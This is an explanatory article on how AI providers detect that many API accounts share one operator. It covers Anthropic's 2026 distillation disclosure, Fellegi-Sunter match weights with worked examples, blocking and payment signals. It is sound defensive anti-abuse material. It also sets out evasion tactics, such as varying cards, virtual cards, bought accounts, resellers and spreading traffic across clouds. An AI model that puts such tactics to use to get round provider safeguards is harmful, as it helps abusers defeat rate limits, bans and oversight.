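# How AI providers link API accounts to a single actor

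## What is being linked, and what a provider can see

Account linkage means inferring that several customer accounts belong to one person or organisation. Companies that sell access to AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, need it because many of their rules apply to each account separately, and a determined customer can open thousands. Computer scientists call the general problem of deciding which records refer to the same real-world entity "entity resolution". Hospitals do it when they merge patient files, where patients mostly want to be recognised. An operator who runs accounts in breach of a provider's terms wants to avoid recognition, so the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that two accounts are unrelated than it would be for two patient files.

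### Accounts, keys and actors

An account is the identity that logs in and pays. Programs reach a model through an API (application programming interface), and each request carries an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify whom to bill. A session is one continuous run of requests, such as a chat or an agent's work on a single task. Providers also group a customer's members, keys and billing into an organisation. At Anthropic, every key belongs to a workspace inside an organisation and cannot be moved to another workspace, and each request counts against the limits of both the workspace and the organisation. An operator can therefore gain capacity by adding organisations, but not by adding keys.

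The actor is the person or organisation that decides what a set of accounts does. No log records the actor. Khilar (2026) notes in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* that a provider sees keys but never the workers, the client processes that use them. A link is a claim, with a stated strength, that two accounts share an actor.

Accounts can resemble each other without having the same owner. They may run the same software, buy access from the same reseller, or serve the same purpose, and each of these relations leaves traces that look much like common ownership. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes cases of all three, as well as common ownership itself. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, ran a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious tie to its parent. PentAGI, a public framework for automated hacking, gives anyone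 who downloads it much the same scaffold (the program around a model that supplies its system prompt, tools and sequence of calls), so unrelated users will look alike. Some accounts that carried traffic for Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic attributes to a shared proxy service. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, had their own tools and working habits, but Anthropic's investigators concluded from their methods and objectives that they belonged to one operation.

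Resellers make the definition of an actor hard to apply, because the reseller decides which account sends a request and the customer decides what it contains. A provider can close the accounts without resolving this ambiguity, but must resolve it to attribute the requests to a particular laboratory.

### The February 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes all of this together. It reports that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, drew more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Their aim was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic did not sell commercial access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell it.

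MiniMax's campaign accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot's for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek's for over 150,000, about one per cent of the total. Anthropic names the most signals for DeepSeek's campaign, although it was the smallest. It found synchronised traffic across the accounts, with identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, which means spreading work over many accounts for speed and concealment. It then used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

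Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types over several access routes, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic cites metadata and infrastructure indicators, and says it checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. That campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. For the three campaigns as a group, Anthropic also lists IP address correlation and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

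A shared payment card or coordinated timing links accounts to each other without identifying their owner. A match with an employee's public profile identifies a person, but only for the accounts where the match appears. Links such as the shared card then extend that identification to the other accounts. Anthropic does not say how much each signal contributed, and the only count of accounts it gives for a single campaign is "hundreds" for Moonshot.

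Repeated prompts were another clue. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless enough when one customer sends it. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts acting together send tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at one specialised skill. Repeated prompts are less helpful when they come through a relay, a service that forwards many customers' requests through accounts it controls. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. An account's membership in that network is good evidence of who ran it, but rather poor evidence of who wrote a given prompt.

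Anthropic has not disclosed how it linked the accounts. It mentions classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts, and Khilar notes that providers generally do not disclose such methods. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how often the links are wrong, and the figure of 24,000 depends on the company's own judgement of which accounts belong together.

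### Why rules for one account fail

Rate limits cap how fast a customer may send requests, and spend limits cap the monthly bill. Anthropic applies both to the organisation, according to its *Rate limits*. An organisation on the Start tier may spend $500 a month, and one on the Scale tier may spend $200,000. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI models in use, reports that OpenAI also counts usage by organisation, with six measures that include requests per minute and tokens per day. An operator with *k* organisations on the same tier has *k* times the allowance of one. Anthropic may start new organisations on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud. An operator then needs more organisations to reach the same total, but the total still grows in proportion to their number.

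Spreading the work across accounts also makes each one less noticeable. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each. Anthropic's current limits let a Start-tier organisation send at least 1,000 requests a minute to any listed Claude model, so the average account's exchanges would fit within one minute of permitted use. Volumes varied widely, and Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges over some hundreds of accounts imply at least 3,400 each. A small software firm might reach even that volume without seeming unusual.

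Bans have the same weakness. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, repeated high-risk requests to GPT-5 bring an error and a warning email, and if they continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access. OpenAI can also block one end user of a customer's product, and in the same guidance it asks developers for controls that keep blocked users "from simply opening a new account". Providers face the same problem with their own customers, because a banned operator loses a credential but keeps its software, prompts and money. In the February case, new accounts replaced banned ones. Later in the year, Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

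Even a precise test can miss most of a campaign's accounts. Khilar cites an earlier test, based on the content of prompts, that flagged between 12 and 31 per cent of a campaign's accounts with a precision (the share of flagged accounts that did belong to the campaign) of 0.94 to 1.00. By September 2026 Anthropic described its policy as attributing proxy traffic to a specific organisation and enforcing against it as a whole, "instead of banning proxy accounts individually".

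### What each access path reveals

A provider links accounts by comparing their attributes, and how many it can see depends on how the customer reaches the model. It sees the most through the web app. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists name, email address, phone number, payment information and the text of conversations. Another passage, which the compliance site ConductAtlas reproduces, adds device type, browser, internet provider, time zone and IP address. On the direct API, requests come from a program instead of a browser, but the provider still sees the paying organisation, the API key, the IP address, the prompts and the exact times at which each request arrived and its answer finished.

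Developers see much less of this when their models run on third-party clouds, though how much less depends on the cloud. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the most closed. AWS runs each model in accounts that the model's developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither logs nor prompts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS looks for misuse itself. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what its classifiers flag. This arrangement is recent. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers had to let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* now calls that setting a legacy mode and states that Bedrock shares no content with model providers.

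Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says that customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, whereas Anthropic says that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both may be true, because Google also says that model providers use automated tools to analyse the logged data, and those tools could run in Google's cloud. On Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service that answers requests, so it processes the prompts and keeps identifiers, usage data and classifier scores, while customers log in and pay through Microsoft's Azure.

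A gateway is an intermediary that offers many developers' models through one connection. It can pass along a safety identifier, which OpenAI's *Safety best practices* defines as a string that uniquely identifies an end user, hashed so that it doesn't reveal their name. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, its gateway forwards the identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta if the customer sets one. At OpenRouter, all requests from a customer account that lack such an identifier share a single identity. More identifying information can be lost when one gateway sends requests through another. *KeyPooling* (2026), which checked the identities leaving five gateways, found that an inner gateway could overwrite the label an outer one had used to distinguish customers.

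| Access path | Registration and payment | Network and client | Prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web app | Name, email, phone number, payment details | Device, browser, IP address, time zone | Visible |
| Direct API | Organisation, key, payment method | IP address, request metadata, timing | Visible |
| Amazon Bedrock | Held by AWS | Held by AWS | Not visible; AWS does any review |
| Google Cloud | Held by Google | Held by Google | Unclear for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
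| Microsoft Foundry | Identifiers and usage data; Azure handles login and payment | Requests pass through an Azure endpoint | Visible |
| Gateway | The gateway's account, perhaps with a hashed end-user label | The gateway's servers | Visible |
| Covert reseller | Whatever the reseller used to register | The reseller's proxies | Visible, with many customers mixed |

*Signals that reach the model's developer, with Claude as the example for the three clouds.*

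The proxy networks in the February case spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party clouds. Anthropic can compare payment cards and addresses for some of such an actor's accounts, but it may have almost nothing to compare for the others. This is probably one reason the company shares technical indicators with cloud providers.

### From attributes to a decision

Linking follows the same five steps whatever the path: collect attributes, choose pairs, score them, cluster the linked accounts, and decide what to do. A provider with six accounts, A to F, would first collect each account's payment card, network addresses, client software, active hours and recurring prompts, then choose which pairs to compare. The number of pairs among *n* accounts is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so six accounts make 15 pairs, 24,000 make about 288 million, and a million make about 500 billion. A practical system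 therefore compares only accounts that share some attribute, which is called blocking.

The provider gives each chosen pair of accounts a score, which should rise sharply when they share something rare and barely at all when they share something common. Suppose A and B use the same payment card, B and C take turns sending the same unusual prompt, and C and D share only that prompt. If all three pairs score above the threshold, clustering puts all four accounts in one set, even though A and D share nothing directly. A person or a rule must then decide whether to ban the set, demand proof of identity, keep watching or do nothing.

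Investigators often start instead with activity that already looks concerning. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes stages that begin with detecting such activity and continue through investigation, attribution and disruption. An account already tied to a campaign by strong evidence, called a seed, greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. In a population of 24,000 accounts, comparing one seed with every other account takes 23,999 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes about 288 million.

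Suppose D belongs to a stranger who copied the prompt from a public tutorial. The link between C and D is then a false link, meaning that different actors control the two accounts, and D's owner may lose access over something done from account A. Suppose also that F belongs to the same operator as A, B and C, but has a new card, a home connection in another country and reworded prompts. Blocking never pairs F with the others for comparison. The result is a missed link, where the system fails to connect two accounts of one actor, and the operator can keep using F after the ban. A higher threshold would have avoided the false link, but it would also leave more of the operator's accounts unlinked. Lowering the threshold would not have found F, because the system never computed a score for it.

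A correct link can still lead to a wrong decision. Khilar included a legitimate company in the timing experiments. It spread one queue of work over ten of its own keys, and its traffic looked exactly like a campaign's. A provider that banned those keys would have correctly linked them to one actor, then misjudged what the company was doing with them.

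## Turning shared attributes into a probability of common control

Two accounts that share a payment card are much more likely to have one owner than two accounts that run the same software, and a scoring system needs a number for each likelihood. The most common statistical method for this comes from *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), by the Canadian government statisticians Fellegi and Sunter. It gave a mathematical basis to a technique that Newcombe and colleagues had devised ten years earlier to match birth records with marriage records. Binette and Steorts report in *(Almost) all of entity resolution* (2022) that the earlier program linked ten records a minute and found about 98.3 per cent of the true matches, and that about 0.7 per cent of its links were wrong. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes Splink, an open-source program that applies the Fellegi-Sunter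 model every week to court, prison and probation files, the largest of which hold about 20 million records each.

### Match weights

The model works on pairs. For each pair of accounts, the analyst notes which signals agree and which disagree. Two rates describe each signal: *m* is the share of same-actor pairs in which it agrees, and *u* is the share of unrelated pairs in which it agrees by coincidence. The match weight of an agreement is

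log₂(*m*/*u*)

in bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the two accounts share an actor. Fellegi and Sunter took the logarithm because it turns multiplication into addition. If the signals are independent of each other, both among same-actor pairs and among unrelated pairs, their weights simply add up.

In ordinary records, *m* largely measures data quality, according to Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, because typing errors and house moves keep it below 1. When an operator is hiding, *m* depends mostly on how much the operator spends on varying details between accounts. Buying a new card for every account reduces *m* for cards to nearly zero. The operator has less influence over *u*, which depends on what other customers do, but can raise it by choosing values that many of them share.

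A disagreement also has a weight, log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is negative whenever *m* is larger than *u*. If 30 per cent of same-actor pairs share a card, a pair with different cards loses only half a bit, because most same-actor pairs also have different cards. A client fingerprint, which is a compact summary of how the customer's program behaves, might agree in 90 per cent of same-actor pairs and 10 per cent of unrelated ones. A disagreement then subtracts 3.2 bits, as much as an agreement adds. Fellegi and Sunter give a missing value a weight of zero. This suits a customer on Amazon Bedrock, whose card the model's developer never sees, because a missing card is not evidence that two accounts belong to different actors.

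The same formula gives rare values more weight. Suppose a fraction *p* of all accounts use a certain block of internet addresses. The probability that two accounts both use it is *p*² if they are unrelated and roughly *m* × *p* if they belong to one actor, so the weight is log₂(*m*/*p*). With *m* at 0.2, a block used by one account in 100,000 adds 14.3 bits, while a large cloud provider's block used by one account in 50 adds only 3.3. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* suggests a floor on *p*, since a very rare value is often an error. Without a floor, two records with the same misspelling of "Siobhan" would get a very large weight, although the name is not especially rare.

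### A worked example

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and one operator controls 50 of them. A million accounts make about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and the operator's 50 accounts make 1,225. Before any evidence, the odds that this operator controls both accounts in a random pair are 1,225 to 5 × 10¹¹, or −28.6 bits. The rates that follow are illustrative.

Now take a pair that agrees on three signals. A shared card (*m* = 0.3, *u* = 10⁻⁷) adds 21.5 bits, a shared address block (0.2 and 10⁻⁵) adds 14.3, and a shared client fingerprint (0.9 and 0.1) adds 3.2:

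−28.6 + 21.5 + 14.3 + 3.2 = 10.4 bits

This comes to odds of about 1,350 to 1 (1,323 to 1 without the rounding), or a probability above 99.9 per cent. Multiplying the rates by the numbers of pairs gives the same result in a more tangible form:

| Signals that agree | Same-actor pairs | Unrelated pairs | Odds of a common actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 1,103 | 50,000,000,000 | 1 to 45 million |
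| Address block | 245 | 5,000,000 | 1 to 20,400 |
| Card | 368 | 50,000 | 1 to 136 |
| Card and address block | 74 | 0.5 | 147 to 1 |
| All three | 66 | 0.05 | 1,323 to 1 |

*Expected numbers of pairs under the illustrative rates. Signals that a row leaves out may agree or disagree.*

The fingerprint alone would match about 5 × 10¹⁰ unrelated pairs. Even the card, by far the strongest signal, matches 136 unrelated pairs for each of the operator's pairs, because there are so many unrelated pairs. A match on all three is very reliable, but only 66 of the operator's 1,225 pairs share all three. A provider would have to link the others through chains of accounts, by merging linked pairs into groups.

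The result depends heavily on population size. With ten million accounts and the same 50-account operator, there are a hundred times as many unrelated pairs, and the odds of common control for a pair that agrees on every attribute fall to 13 to 1. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) describes the same problem in administrative data, where the risk of merging distinct people grows with the population.

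Starting from a seed account requires fewer comparisons and improves the prior odds of common control. Of the other 999,999 accounts, 49 belong to the same operator, so the prior odds are −14.3 bits, compared with −28.6 in a search through all pairs. A card shared with the seed is then enough by itself to raise the odds to 147 to 1, though the same match is weak evidence in the all-pairs search.

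In practice, nobody knows the prior. The example counts only the pairs of accounts held by one operator, but many real customers have several accounts, most of them presumably for legitimate reasons. With a thousand operators of the same size, the prior odds of common control would be a thousand times higher, and a shared card alone would bring the odds to about 7 to 1 in favour.

Fellegi and Sunter set out to control error rates rather than compute a probability, so their main result needs no prior. Their rule has two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one become links, pairs below the lower one become non-links, and those in between are "possible links" for a person to examine. They proved that, for any chosen rates of false and missed links, ranking pairs by *m*/*u* leaves the fewest pairs for a person to examine. Because these rates apply to each pair, even a low rate can produce many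 false links in a large population. Among a million accounts, one false link per million unrelated pairs means about 500,000 false links.

### Which pairs to compare

Blocking makes the calculation feasible by comparing only some pairs of records and treating the rest as non-links. Fellegi and Sunter gave the example of comparing only records whose surnames sound alike. Blocking lowers the rate of false links but raises the rate of missed ones. *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage* (Daggy, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes linking 779,466 patient records from a county health department, which make about 3 × 10¹¹ pairs. Requiring the same first and last name cut these to 618,213 pairs.

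Account data has no such convenient field, since anyone can easily make up a name. In the worked example, comparing only accounts that share a card or an address block would reduce 500 billion pairs to about 5 million. But 56 per cent of the operator's pairs share neither, so they would never be scored. Also comparing accounts that share a fingerprint would add most of those pairs, along with 50 billion unrelated ones.

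A better solution is to combine weak signals. Splink's *What are Blocking Rules?* recommends a long list of strict rules over a short list of loose ones, because a pair only has to satisfy one rule to be compared. A provider might compare accounts that share a fingerprint and signed up in the same hour, and accounts that share a fingerprint and a phone prefix. Common values need special care, because the number of pairs in a block grows with the square of its size. An address block with 20,000 accounts makes 200 million pairs, ten times the limit Splink's *Choosing blocking rules to optimise runtime* suggests for a standard laptop.

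### Estimating the rates without labels

The rate *u* is fairly easy to estimate. In the example, only one pair in about 400 million belongs to the operator, so almost all pairs in a random sample are unrelated, and the analyst can count how often each signal agrees. The sample must be large, however, because ten million random pairs would contain only about one shared card, and a billion would contain about a hundred. Splink's *Specifying and estimating a linkage model* recommends at least ten million pairs for large datasets and says a billion is often appropriate.

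Estimating *m* seems to require knowing which pairs share an actor, and that is what the provider is trying to find out. Fellegi and Sunter escaped the circle with algebra: with three independent signals, the observed frequencies of agreement give seven equations in seven unknowns. Winkler and Jaro later proposed expectation-maximisation, which Splink also uses. It starts from guesses for the rates and for λ, the share of pairs that match. For each pair with a pattern of agreements γ, it computes the probability of a match,

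λ*m*(γ) / (λ*m*(γ) + (1 − λ)*u*(γ)),

where *m*(γ) and *u*(γ) are the probabilities of that pattern among matching and unrelated pairs. It then re-estimates *m* for each signal from these probabilities, so that a pair with a probability of 0.8 counts as eight-tenths of a match. The two steps alternate until the rates stop changing. The procedure needs no labels because matching pairs tend to agree on several signals at once, while unrelated pairs seldom agree on more than one or two.

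Splink runs the procedure inside blocks. If every pair in a block shares a card, Splink can use that block to estimate *m* for addresses and fingerprints but not for cards, which need a second run on a different block. To estimate λ, Splink counts the pairs that satisfy a few strict rules and divides that number by a guess at the share of true matches the rules catch. The guess in its tutorial is 70 per cent, which gives an estimate of one match in every 336 pairs among 1,000 sample records. If the true share is half the guess, the prior is too low by only one bit.

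The scarcity of matches is more worrying. In the worked example, the operator's pairs make up only 0.7 per cent even of the pairs that share a card. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) found in simulations of 32,000 people that the estimation can work when matches are far scarcer than about 5 per cent of pairs, the level below which many practitioners believed it would fail. However, the analyst must know the share of matches and the signals must be independent, and a provider can't count on either condition.

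The group of pairs that the procedure finds may also not be the group with a common actor. The procedure separates pairs that match on many attributes from pairs that match on few, and two strangers who buy access from the same reseller may match on many. The estimates will not stay correct for long, either. Fellegi and Sunter allowed old weights to be used on new files only while the process that generates the records stays the same, and operators change that process in response to bans.

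### Signals with a common source

The sum in the worked example treated the card and the IP address as independent evidence, but they may not be. If a business incubator pays for its tenants' software with its own card and also supplies their internet connection, two tenants with unrelated projects will share both attributes only because they share an incubator, and the score will count that connection twice.

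The correct weight for a matching address depends on how often addresses match among pairs of accounts that already share a card. Suppose they match in half of the card-sharing pairs run by the same actor and in half of the unrelated card-sharing pairs. The address then adds no evidence, and the total falls from 10.4 bits to −3.9. The odds go from 1,350 to 1 in favour of a common actor to about 15 to 1 against. The expected number of unrelated pairs that share both card and address rises from less than one to 25,000.

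Fellegi and Sunter knew that dependence between attributes would make the probabilities inaccurate, but they believed the links would still be reliable if the files held enough identifying information. Later work partly supports them. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), the preprint of Binette and Steorts's review, describes a 2019 comparison in which modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the attributes discriminated poorly but made little difference when they discriminated well. Daggy and colleagues found that telephone number and zip code agreed together much more often than independence would predict. The independence model produced 1,152 matches, while a model that allowed for the dependence produced 1,082. The extra 70 were probably false, although nobody checked them by hand.

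This reassurance probably does not apply to accounts. In the health data, nearly 4 per cent of the pairs left after blocking were matches, so the prior odds of a match were not very low. In a search over all accounts, the card and the address must together provide more than 28 bits of evidence, and a 14-bit error decides the outcome.

One remedy is to group signals that share a source and score them as one. Daggy and colleagues describe an earlier approach that merges two fields into a single comparison with four outcomes, which here would be a match on card and address, card only, address only, or neither. Each outcome gets its own *m* and *u*. Splink recommends the same for names, because "Mohammed Khan" is a fairly common full name even though neither half is especially common in its data. Grouping gets unwieldy with more signals, since ten yes-or-no signals have 1,024 possible outcomes.

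A joint model keeps the signals separate and adds interaction terms only for the pairs of signals that need them. Daggy and colleagues first fitted the independence model, then compared the correlation it predicted for each pair of fields with the correlation in the data. Where the two differed by more than about 0.05, they added an interaction term and refitted the model. The method is practical, but it can correct for overlap between signals only when that overlap shows up in the data. A reseller that appeared last week may have left too few account pairs to reveal it.

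A learned classifier can learn such interactions automatically. If a shared address does not change the probability of common control among pairs that share a card, a decision tree that splits first on the card and then on the address will not raise its estimate when the address also matches. To learn this, the tree needs labelled examples of unrelated accounts that share both a card and an address, such as the incubator's tenants.

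### Rules, scores and learned models

Hand-written rules, such as "link two accounts if they share a card and an address block", are still the most common method in practice, according to Binette and Steorts. Splink's *Types of Record Linkage* describes rules as needing little computation and capable of high precision, but prone to missing matches. Comparisons in epidemiology have consistently favoured probabilistic scores. The Ministry of Justice rejected rules for similar reasons, and because large sets of them are hard to manage.

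Doidge and Harron argue in *Demystifying probabilistic linkage* that most of the differences between linking by rule and linking by score come from how people implement them. The worked example supports this. If the provider links every pair with better than even odds, the score gives exactly the same links as the rule about card and address, whether or not the fingerprints match. The score becomes more useful with more signals, and it lets the provider require stronger evidence for a ban than for further investigation.

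Learned models replace *m* and *u* with a classifier trained on labelled pairs. *A Robust and Efficient Pipeline for Enterprise-Level Large-Scale Entity Resolution* (2025) reports that these models consistently outperform rules in practical use. In *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), which draws on work at Walmart, Pavani, Aluri and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on six public datasets, with at most 10,000 training records each. A neural network performed best on three datasets and a decision-tree method on the other three, so they recommend training several models each time and keeping the best. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true matches found, was above 0.96 on five datasets but only 0.54 on the sixth, a set of bibliographic records.

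They also used a large language model, but only to label training pairs. The model cost about $450 per million pairs, compared with $12 for the small classifiers trained on its labels. At those prices, scoring all 500 billion pairs in the worked example would cost $225 million with the language model or $6 million with a small classifier. Scoring only the 5 million pairs that remain after blocking would cost about $2,250 or $60, respectively.

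Pavani and colleagues brought rules back as a check on the classifiers. A clear conflict in an identifying field vetoes a match, so two restaurants with different telephone numbers stay apart whatever the classifier's score. On the restaurant data, this raised cluster purity, roughly the share of records grouped with the right entity, from 53 to 84 per cent. A provider should be wary of copying the veto, because operators, unlike restaurants, buy second telephone numbers to avoid recognition and could break any link for the price of a SIM card. Pavani and colleagues also require a higher score for pairs with few filled-in fields. This suits account data better, because accounts that arrive through clouds and gateways often have few fields to compare.

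The main obstacle to learned models is a shortage of labels. Binette and Steorts mention one neural network for linking records that needed more than 10 million labelled pairs. A provider's labels come mostly from campaigns it has already caught, so a classifier trained on them will be best at finding operators who make the same mistakes. Match weights have the same bias if the provider estimates *m* from those campaigns. But with match weights, an investigator can see that 21.5 bits of the evidence for a link come from a shared card, find out that the card belongs to an incubator, and subtract those bits.

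## Payment instruments and registration details

In the worked example, a shared card counted for more than any other signal. A provider can compare cards without holding their numbers, because payment companies such as Stripe keep the number and give the merchant a card token, a string that stands for it. Stripe's *The Card object* calls this string a fingerprint and suggests using it to check whether two customers signed up with the same card. Gr4vy, another payment company, makes its version with a keyed hash, a one-way scrambling of the card number that depends on a secret key. The same number always gives the same token, and nobody without the key can recreate the token.

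Stripe gives two merchants different tokens for the same card, according to its *How can I detect duplicate cards or bank accounts?*, so two AI companies could not find a common customer by exchanging tokens. Stripe can make that comparison itself. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, write that Radar, Stripe's fraud-detection product, checks how a card behaved after free trials at other businesses. A renewed card keeps its token because the token does not depend on the expiry date. But Apple Pay can supply a different number from the card's own, so someone who types in the card number for one account and uses Apple Pay for another may appear to have two cards without trying to evade detection.

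The first digits of a card number identify the bank or company that issued it. Suppose an operator always uses the same issuer. By the formula for rare values, a matching issuer adds 4.3 bits if one customer in 20 uses that issuer and 10 bits if one in 1,000 does. The provider should count these bits only when the card numbers differ, because identical card numbers always share an issuer.

### What unrelated customers share

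Providers do not publish how often unrelated customers agree on each attribute, so the comparison below is qualitative.

| Attribute | Agreement between unrelated customers | Innocent reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Card token | Rare | Families, employers, agencies that pay for clients |
| Issuer prefix | Common for a large bank, rare for a small one | Same bank or virtual-card company |
| Billing name | Common for some names | Namesakes |
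| Billing address | Occasional | Households, shared offices |
| Phone number | Rare | Relatives, colleagues, reassigned numbers |
| Email domain | Very common for Gmail, rare for a small firm | Same mail service or employer |
| Naming pattern | Common | Habits such as first name, surname, digit |
| Hour of sign-up | Rare on a quiet day, common after a launch | News, classes, company training |
| Promotional credit | Common for a public offer, rare for a personal referral | Same advertisement, friends who refer each other |

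*How often registration and payment details coincide by chance or for innocent reasons.*

Customers type in their own billing details, so a match between two accounts may be weak evidence that the same actor controls both. Stripe records whether the billing address passed a check, but a thief who has the cardholder's address can pass it too.

Phone numbers are harder to invent. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that a customer must verify a number before creating a first API key, but not for later keys. A number can be used for at most three such verifications, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*, and Anthropic also allows three Claude accounts per number. These limits sometimes block legitimate users. In *Why do we need phone number verification for enterprise codex accounts?*, a startup employee, clairebear1, complained of hitting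 the limit when using a personal number for work. Google advises customers whose number it rejects to use a relative's or friend's, so people may share a number without having anything to do with each other's accounts.

When a program generates account names, the naming pattern can be strong evidence that the accounts are linked. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. They reduced each name to a sequence of character types, such as a capital, some lower-case letters and a digit, and noted which parts of the name recurred in the screen name or email address. One merchant's accounts, for example, paired "Wendy Hunt" with "WendyHunt5" and a Hotmail address made of random letters and four digits. Using these patterns and details such as how quickly the sign-up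 form was completed, they could recognise 95 per cent of the accounts they had bought, with an estimated precision of 99.99 per cent.

They did not expect the method to stay accurate once sellers could adapt, and sellers now have better tools. In Stripe's April 2026 talk *How AI changes the fight against fraud*, the speaker said that generative AI had made gibberish addresses and inconsistent names useless as signs of fraud. That is probably too sweeping, since Radar still scores email domains, but sellers can now easily avoid a pattern as crude as Wendy Hunt's.

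A more basic problem is that a naming pattern points to whoever made the accounts, so two unrelated buyers could look like one operator. Accounts from one of the Twitter merchants matched the patterns of nine others, which suggests that the merchants shared software or resold each other's stock.

Sign-up times can help link accounts when operators create the accounts themselves. If customers signed up evenly over a year, one in 8,760 pairs of unrelated accounts would have been created in the same hour. If a tenth of the pairs created by a single operator also shared an hour, a match would add 9.8 bits of evidence that one operator created both accounts. It would add far less in the hours after a popular model launch, when many unrelated customers sign up.

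### Virtual cards, stolen cards and bought accounts

A virtual card has its own number but draws on an existing account, so an operator can pay for each AI account with a different card. The card tokens then no longer match, though the issuer may. Lin and Wang say that Stripe uses the card number's prefix to recognise brands of virtual card. Prepaid cards behave similarly, and Stripe's card record labels them as prepaid. Neither type is good evidence of abuse by itself. In the April talk, Stripe advised against blocking all virtual cards because many customers use them for privacy and security.

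The remaining signals are weaker, but they can be enough in a narrow search. Two of the 50 accounts in the worked example use different virtual cards from an issuer that one customer in 1,000 uses, and they signed up in the same hour. The shared issuer adds 10 bits of evidence for a common actor, the shared hour adds 9.8, and the different card numbers subtract half a bit. In a search over all pairs, the odds are still about 630 to 1 against a common actor, but if one of the accounts is a seed, they are about 32 to 1 in favour. This assumes that issuer and hour are independent, which would be false if the card company had just advertised a discount on the provider's service.

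Behaviour after funding can add to this. An honest customer tends to try a service before using it heavily, whereas *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft* (Roberts, 2026) reports that thieves use agents to exhaust an account's credit within minutes. But accounts with similar spending may be innocent, or at least unrelated. Cursor, an AI coding tool, used to waive the charge for any request that ended in an error, and it counted cancellations as errors. Many users learned to cancel just before a request finished and keep the code. Instructions had appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, so accounts with this distinctive habit could easily have belonged to people with no connection to each other.

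Stolen cards are riskier evidence of a link, because the card's rightful owner may also be a customer. Suppose an operator pays for five accounts with a stolen card, and the owner uses the same card for a sixth. All six accounts have the same token. If the provider starts from one of the operator's five, the rates in the worked example give odds of 147 to 1 that the owner is part of the operation. These odds are wrong because theft gives unrelated people the same card, and an estimate of *u* from ordinary customers will miss most of those cases.

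A payment dispute can correct the error, but it may arrive weeks after the ban. Bakouch, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, says that Stripe can now predict which payments will bring a fraud warning from the card network. A provider could use such a prediction to avoid treating the card as evidence of a link until it knows who the owner is. The owner's account should be removed from the cluster. The five other accounts may still belong together, though that is uncertain if the thief sold the number to several people. Innocent customers can also be linked to attackers without a stolen card. Cursor has seen attackers obtain an invitation to a real customer's team, then invite large numbers of bots. The customer's billing details would link it to every bot.

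Buying ready-made accounts separates registration from use. The merchants in the Twitter study typically held an account for a month before selling it, and one sold accounts that were nearly a year old. They registered accounts at uniformly random hours and sold them in blocks that sometimes spanned months, so Thomas and colleagues rejected sign-up timing as a signal. Careful registration also protected the merchants' accounts from bans on related accounts. Twitter eventually suspended 57 per cent of the unused accounts bought through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, but only 5 per cent of those from web shops, which had more resources to prevent their accounts from being linked.

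The name and email on a bought account describe the seller, while a card added later describes the buyer. The sale may not be final. Someone else later logged into 10 per cent of the accounts the researchers had bought, and 6 per cent went to a new buyer. An account can therefore have different actors at different times, and a single link between two accounts does not capture this.

### How common repeat sign-ups are

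Bakouch reported in May 2026 that Stripe links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to multi-account abuse, in which one person opens several accounts to reuse promotions or spread out the use of stolen cards. Stripe sells a remedy for this abuse, and Bakouch gives neither a method nor an error rate. The claim also varies between sources. In the April talk, 14 per cent of new accounts were "suspected" of such abuse. On a product page, Stripe says that one in six registrations come from bad actors it already knows, and Roberts quotes Stripe's chief executive as attributing one in six to token thieves. A customer suspected of opening several accounts is not necessarily a known bad actor or a token thief.

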